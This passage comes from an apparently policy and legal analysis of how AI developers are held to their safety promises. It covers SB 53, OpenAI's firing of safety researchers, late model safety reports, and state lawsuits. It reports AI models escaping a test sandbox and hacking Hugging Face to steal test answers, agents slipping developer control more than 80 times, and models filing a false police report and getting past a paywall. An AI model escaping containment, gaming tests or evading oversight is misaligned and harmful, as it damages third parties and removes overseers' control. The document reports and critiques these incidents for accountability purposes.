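Late changes to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects. Earlier drafts counted contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as employees, but the final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Critics objected that the person who notices a danger may have some other job. For example, SB 53 would not protect a Larkspur product engineer who came across the pathogen results. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, so it would cover the engineer for reporting a breach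 of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, and would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers whether or not anyone had broken a law. Congress had not passed it as of January 2026. The Information has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

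Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to the government or within the company. The letter's signatories had also wanted to approach independent experts, which neither text protects. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. A nonprofit has no public mandate to receive a company's secrets and may be less able to guard them. But nonprofits such as METR often have more expertise in frontier AI than the authorities an employee could lawfully contact.

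### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that summer in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI had let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident, and Korbak was their technical contact.

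OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo to staff, one of its research leaders wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes they mishandled.

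The researchers described on X the reasons they were given for being fired, and published a four-page letter on 8 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. In their letter, the three said current employees were now afraid to speak up.

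Twenty House Democrats took up the case on 29 October. In a letter described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Many people use disappearing messages routinely, though they would look suspicious to a company hunting a leak. Once the messages are gone, neither side can use them to prove what the researchers shared.

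Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the three researchers broke its rules. But even by the company's own account, its policy offers little protection to someone who talks to outside experts. In January OpenAI had listed unauthorized disclosure to third parties and unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. It promised to protect people who reported to government authorities, but not those who reported to METR or Redwood. If the researchers shared confidential information with Greenblatt without permission, OpenAI could fire them without breaking its written promises, whatever their motives. If they didn't, they lost their jobs over contacts made partly for work, and the policy gave them no stated right to appeal.

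The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, also cited a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. It isn't clear whether the two employees used the formal channel. If they had, a compliance review might have changed little, because the executives already knew about the concern and had made their decision. Casar's group gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. No reply seems to have been published.

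## Public criticism of late and missing safety reports

In 2025 several frontier developers released models whose safety reports were late or missing. Journalists, researchers and politicians could see this without inside information, and they complained in public. Few of them could penalize a company for ignoring them. The longest of these disputes, over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows roughly what complaints alone could achieve.

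### From the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lawmakers' letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that the model beat rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google called the release "experimental", but within days it had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

When Fortune asked about the missing card, a Google spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental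 releases were a way to collect feedback and that Google would publish the card at the model's production launch.

Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model and a week after Fortune's article. It was six pages long (TIME counted eight) and contained little about safety tests. The card that OpenAI published that week for its o3 and o4-mini models ran to 31.5 pages, 16 of them on the most severe risks (Future of Life Institute, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's card "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before it finished testing, or was holding back results until a fuller launch. Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a more complete report "once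 per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025).

On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. Google had found that the model was significantly better at tasks such as hacking, though not yet dangerous. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" for the first time. A longer technical report followed in late June. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of these later documents named the testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

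PauseAI campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. It called a protest against Google DeepMind for 30 June, expecting more than 100 people, and its British branch, PauseAI UK, had volunteers email their members of Parliament. On 29 August the branch published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive signed by 60 UK lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. It now has 63 signatories. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to state for each model which outsiders had tested it and when. Joseph Miller, the branch's director, said other companies had also committed apparent violations, but his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

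Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said its models underwent checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also told TIME, which had the letter before publication, that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said it had given the model to the British institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute had no chance to find a problem before the public started using the model.

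### Whether Google broke a promise

The lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought Google had not necessarily broken them, because the companies had promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities" but not to do so by the day of release. Google's 2023 White House pledge to publish reports on major new models did not set that deadline either.

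He is right about the wording. The text in AGORA gives a deadline for safety frameworks but not for reports on individual models. But most people who heard the promise would have assumed that the report would come with the model, because that is when users need the information. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier, always published its report on a model just after releasing the next one. It would technically keep such a promise, but nobody deciding whether to use its newest model would have a report on it. At the pace of releases in 2026, even a short delay could have this effect. Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Some delay may be reasonable, since a company might rush its tests if the report were due on launch day. A fixed limit of, say, a month would allow for that, but Google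 hadn't set one.

Another clause commits companies to assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this clause, and the evidence supports little more than that. Google says it ran its own tests before release, and "as appropriate" leaves the use of outsiders largely to the company. The clause also mentions companies' home governments, but Google's is the American government, so the clause did not plainly require Google to go to the British institute first.

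PauseAI had a better argument from paragraph VIII, which commits companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. Google could have complied in one sentence, but it published a model card, an update and a technical report without this explanation, and didn't answer reporters who asked about it. Google also couldn't cite commercial secrecy, because the commitments allow that exception for the earlier paragraphs but not for paragraph VIII.

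On the more natural reading of paragraph VIII, Google did break a promise by failing for five months to explain who outside the company had tested the model, though this was a narrower breach than the late card suggested. Google's best defense would be that the paragraph asks how a company works with outsiders in general, and doesn't require a new account with every model. But a general account would have misled people here. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute for evaluation, so readers would probably have assumed that it had done the same with this one before release. Stein-Perlman also came to accept that on balance Google hadn't fully complied, but added that he might just not care much about these particular commitments, since he thought most of the risk came from companies' internal use of their models.

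### Reports from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI had also been late. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research, a tool that carries out research on the web, and it published the safety report 22 days later. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing". In April it released GPT-4.1 with no report. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* recounts that a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did beat it on many benchmarks, but OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose risks it had measured and found to be below its danger thresholds. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

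xAI said even less. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, in the same week that an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and it published no card. The company didn't respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done no testing and said it had checked the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Marks works for a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but Hendrycks's statement hadn't answered his questions.

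xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, nearly five weeks after Fortune's story. TIME was still reporting on 29 August that no report existed, so xAI can't have publicized it widely. The blog ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, described it as the company's first model card, which means that Grok 3 never had one at launch.

### Delays from 2025 to 2026

The number of days between a flagship model's public release and its safety report is a useful measure of whether companies changed.

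| Model | Public release | Safety report | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | 12 at most |
| OpenAI: o3 | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Date not established | Not established |
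| xAI: Grok 3 | February 2025 | None at launch | No report |
| xAI: Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 |
| xAI: Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | Published, date not established | Not established |
| xAI: Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Published, date not established | Not established |
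| xAI: Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Date not established | Not established |

Google and xAI improved during 2025. OpenAI was already prompt in reporting on its flagships, and its lapses involved products that it treated differently. It is unclear whether the improvement lasted through 2026, because Google and OpenAI have released newer flagships since those in the table, and the delays for all three companies' newest models have not been established.

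xAI's prompt reporting didn't last through the spring. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) bears the date of the model's launch, but the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) came out 49 days after the beta release, if the trade site that published *Grok 4.20* dated the beta correctly. AI CERTs, another trade source, reports in *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* that xAI opened the model to developers on 10 March, which would make the delay 28 days. xAI has put "last updated" dates on some of its cards, so it may also have posted an earlier version. The length of the delay depends on which release counts. The lawmakers raised the same problem with Google, since a company that releases a model in stages can choose the stage at which its duty to report begins.

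The dates also don't show who did the testing. OpenAI has been the most open about this. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes, among others, as testers of its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside tests, but its passages on biological, chemical and nuclear risks identify the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". These evaluators tested a slightly earlier version of the model. In a December post about its partnership with the UK institute, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3, but did not specify which of them had run which tests. xAI is harder to compare, but in July 2026 the reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*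 (2026) gave it a D- for risk assessment, which includes outside testing, and gave OpenAI and Google a C+.

A company can publish its safety report on time and still give testers little time to work. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating it. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio's biological tests ran for eight days. These figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and miclchen spot-checked. They concern different testers doing different work, so they don't establish that OpenAI has been cutting testing time. But eight days is well short of the minimum of 20 business days that is appropriate for most such evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

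### Criticism, law and other causes

Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, while it was still calling the model a preview, although Doshi had indicated that the card would come with the production launch. Fortune's article had appeared a week earlier, so the criticism may well have led Google to publish the card sooner. It probably wasn't why Google produced a card at all, because Google had said one was coming before the article appeared. The update of 28 April is somewhat better evidence of influence, because it added the test results that Bankston had said were missing and at least acknowledged outside testers after reporters had asked about them.

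The lawmakers' letter, and TIME's questions about it, led to the admission about the British institute. They may also have changed what Google did next. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that Google gave the institute Gemini 3 Pro before its release, a couple of months after the letter. Critics had faulted Google for not doing this, which makes coincidence less likely. But PauseAI UK didn't say that the letter was the cause, even though it was seeking donations when it wrote this. Google may have just resumed working with the institute as it had on earlier models. It doesn't appear to have met the letter's other demands, for a definition of deployment and a timetable for reports. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page offers full evaluation results in safety reports, but sets no deadline for them.

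xAI's first card is harder to explain. It followed weeks of criticism, and the company had never published one before. But xAI also had customers to satisfy. Microsoft's *Grok 4* listing, which offers the model to businesses, refers buyers to xAI's model card and warns them that Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it offers in the same way. A cloud company that resells a model has practical reasons to want documentation, whatever the newspapers are writing. The European code also came out in July 2025, a month before the card.

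New law explains more of what happened from late 2025 on. SB 53, which passed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. It can't account for the cards that Google and xAI published earlier, in April and August. But by November, when Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 came out, both companies knew the duty was coming, and it would have made sense to start complying early. The clearest evidence of the law's effect is that xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and opened it with a statement that it complies with the act. The Future of Life Institute also reported that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Yet the long delay for Grok 4.20 came after SB 53 was in force, so a legal duty evidently didn't guarantee a prompt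 report either.

Once companies did publish, critics could check the contents. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy only systems that gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. An update to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out the discrepancy. xAI argued that the model was meant for coding and posed little risk, but didn't directly acknowledge that it had exceeded its own limit. Because the framework was voluntary, critics could do little more than publicize the discrepancy.

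## Complaints once safety frameworks had the force of law

When xAI exceeded its own limit on dishonest answers in August 2025, critics could complain only to the public. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Anyone who notices a violation can report it to the state's attorney general, who can sue the developer.

### What SB 53 requires

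The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But SB 53 leaves the content to the company, and sets no test that a model must pass or level of risk at which work must stop.

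| What the company must produce | Deadline | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year | Yes |
| Any material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | Yes |
| Report on a new model, including its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part | By release | Yes, though the company may redact some details |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | No |
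| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No, but the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027 |

A large developer that fails to produce these documents, breaks its framework or misleads people about following it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review what they send.

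Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis from the California Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. They also excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims.

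When Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier, gave its testers nine days instead of the promised four weeks, it risked only embarrassment and perhaps a lost customer. Under SB 53, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But SB 53 has no penalty for weakening a promise, so before its next launch Larkspur could change "four weeks" to "adequate time", provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

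### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group made the first prominent accusation under the new law within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove the existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. It completed 80% of the scenarios in a test on simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model deserved the rating but applied it as a precaution.

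OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for several safeguards when a model is rated High. Some protect against misuse by customers, and OpenAI put those in place, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests and setting up automated monitoring of conversations. Others protect against misalignment, in which the model itself deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, said OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

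The two sides disagreed about when the framework requires those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, summarizes it as requiring them when the company uses a model rated High heavily for internal research. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. In the system card, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied whatever the model's autonomy. It promised to be more explicit in future versions.

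Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, came to the same conclusion, Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that draws on the Midas Project's research.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but can't pursue a plan for long would struggle to sabotage much. But if OpenAI wanted that rule, SB 53 would have allowed it to amend the framework before the release. Instead, it explained its intention in the report on the model that benefited from this reading.

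OpenAI's evidence about the model's autonomy was also weak. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. It had rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule out that ability, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

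The system card contains OpenAI's more damaging admission that its monitoring of how staff used such models did not protect against harm well enough to satisfy a formal review of internal risks. OpenAI had been doing this monitoring for five months, but not in real time. So if the framework did require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had probably broken it. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but none for breaking a framework, though a court might well treat an honest misreading as a minor violation.

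California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the power to test this in court. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). A longer version of the interview, published in The Standard under the same title, adds that the state had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of OpenAI's products. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed. OpenAI also seems to have left the disputed text unchanged for months, since Nolan's summary of the framework in late July still had no autonomy condition.

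Even a successful case would have cost OpenAI little money. Gallagher compares the maximum penalty of $1 million with the company's $730 billion valuation, which is like fining someone with $730,000 one dollar. A court's finding that OpenAI had broken its safety rules would probably have hurt the company more than the fine.

### Google's and Anthropic's frameworks

The Midas Project also questioned Google that month. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after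 the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the public used that model for a week without a report. SB 53 requires a report on a "substantially modified" model, but it lets each company describe in its framework how it decides what is substantial.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its older, more detailed policy as a voluntary one. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner and says that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. One argument for keeping the two apart is that a company facing a penalty for every broken promise may stop making ambitious ones, whereas it can still make them in a voluntary policy. But in February Anthropic also dropped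 the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Outsiders who want to hold Anthropic to a promise in court therefore have fewer binding commitments to rely on than the older policy would suggest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a two-and-a-half-day attack, an approximate figure, by hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

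Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, watchdogs asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level above High. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought the models appeared to qualify. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the models didn't qualify, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

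Johnston also noticed a weakness in this argument. The first part of the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. A single break-in also can't show what a model would do against many hardened systems. The second part fits the incident better, because the models attacked another company without anyone directing them to. Whether they met it depends on how new their strategy was and how well Hugging Face was defended. OpenAI didn't tell Fortune whether it considered the models Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

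The incident also undercut OpenAI's defense from February. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, so even on OpenAI's narrower reading, High models like these would need misalignment safeguards. OpenAI might reply that a test isn't the heavy internal use that the framework is meant to cover. Still, the company had admitted five months earlier that its internal monitoring couldn't prevent harm, and the attack exposed much the same weakness. A prosecution over GPT-5.3-Codex might not have prevented the attack, which involved later models and a different setting.

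SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report what happened. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury, or harm that the law defines as catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone, and a developer could argue for weeks about whether the risk had materially increased. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet, but a developer could have kept a break-in secret without clearly violating the law if the victim hadn't noticed it.

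### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before California's did. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a demand for answers about the company's "complete lack of oversight". California served its own subpoena at the end of September, as part of a formal investigation that Attorney General Bonta had already announced (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law nationally, followed with demands in October.

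Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta says it otherwise stonewalled. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

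Other companies have had such incidents too. In a complaint filed four days earlier, four advocacy groups noted that an Anthropic model had submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another had got past a paywall to Georgia's vote counts. But this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI told the public its testing was strictly controlled when it wasn't.

The cover of Bonta's complaint cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, an old doctrine against endangering the community. It doesn't cite SB 53, although a violation of SB 53 could count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties. Even if each of the 80 incidents were a separate violation, which is doubtful, the maximum would be little more than $80 million. Under the other two laws, a judge can order OpenAI to change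 how it tests models. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office alleges testing without adequate safeguards and monitoring, which such an order could address directly.

The unfair competition law may also let private groups sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, but SB 53 also preserves people's rights and remedies under other laws. So a private group could argue that a company that broke its framework competed unfairly, and ask for a court order instead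 of a penalty.

The groups will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which is hard when the main harm is in the future. California's supreme court has accepted that an organization can sometimes meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice. A judge might still hesitate to stop five companies' research under a general competition statute. A judge could more easily grant a narrower request, such as an order that a company run the tests it promised in its framework.

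### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI changed several things between July and November, but the investigations didn't cause all of them.

| Response | Compelled, voluntary or already planned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review and technical report on the attack | Already planned when the subpoenas arrived | OpenAI promised both in July |
| Disclosure of further incidents | Compelled, at least in part | OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 to the attorney general, who was investigating; outsiders had found some of the incidents themselves |
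| Letter to Governor Gavin Newsom | Voluntary | A letter to the governor is not one of SB 53's duties |
| Support for audits in the FRONTIER Act | Voluntary | The bill was still before Congress |
| Wider monitoring of models | Partly planned | OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring in February |
| Embedded outside assessors | Voluntary | SB 53 requires a company to describe its use of outside assessors but not to admit any |

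The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill in Congress that would make the largest developers submit their models to independent audits. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The timing suggests that the attack influenced the decision. But a company gives up little by supporting a bill that has not passed, and an audit requirement would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

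The monitoring is a more practical change. In October METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used in July to watch its internal AI agents. Also in October, OpenAI announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company had said in February that it was speeding up this work, so it would probably have extended its monitoring eventually, but the attack and METR's findings are the most likely reasons that it covered testing and training by October.

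In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish their own findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Bonta sued at about the same time, but OpenAI had probably begun negotiating with the assessors before then. Anthropic had also given METR similar access a month earlier, though no state had sued it. Competition between the companies and alarm at incidents across the industry explain the agreements better than the California case does.

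OpenAI seems not to have met the watchdogs' original demand. There is no sign that it declared the July models Critical or halted development under its framework, and Bonta's November complaint described the company as still building models far more advanced than those on the market.

The White House's AI task force also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such auditors would add little to the assessors already in place if a developer could choose what the auditors examined and redact their findings.

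## Attorneys general and the reversal of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit relies on laws that apply to businesses in general. He also had an older power over OpenAI, because a charity controlled it. In 2025 he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, used that power to stop OpenAI from ending the charity's control.

### The charity and the business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and raised $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed about $10 billion, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and sold stakes in it. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors that its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity came before any obligation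 to make a profit.

OpenAI (2024) published a plan to end nonprofit control on 27 December 2024. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing such sums wanted conventional shares.

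| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Revised plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The corporation's own board | The nonprofit, which appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them |
| What directors put first | The mission | A balance between the mission, shareholders and others affected | The same balance |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
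| What the nonprofit owns | A capped stake and all profit above the caps | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit |

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the charity owned. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers argued that the charitable assets were mainly financial stakes in the for-profit. On that view, the nonprofit could give up control without losing anything the law protects, as long as it received shares of fair value. Critics thought control was the most important asset. If a charity founded to protect a forest sells it to a logging company at full market price and spends the money on schools, the charity has received fair value but abandoned its purpose.

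### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they betray their duties, and the people it is meant to help usually have no right to sue, so the law relies on the attorney general to sue them. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

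Either attorney general could have asked a court to block the deal. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI if it lasted a year or two, because the delay might have put its recent investments at risk. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that those investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

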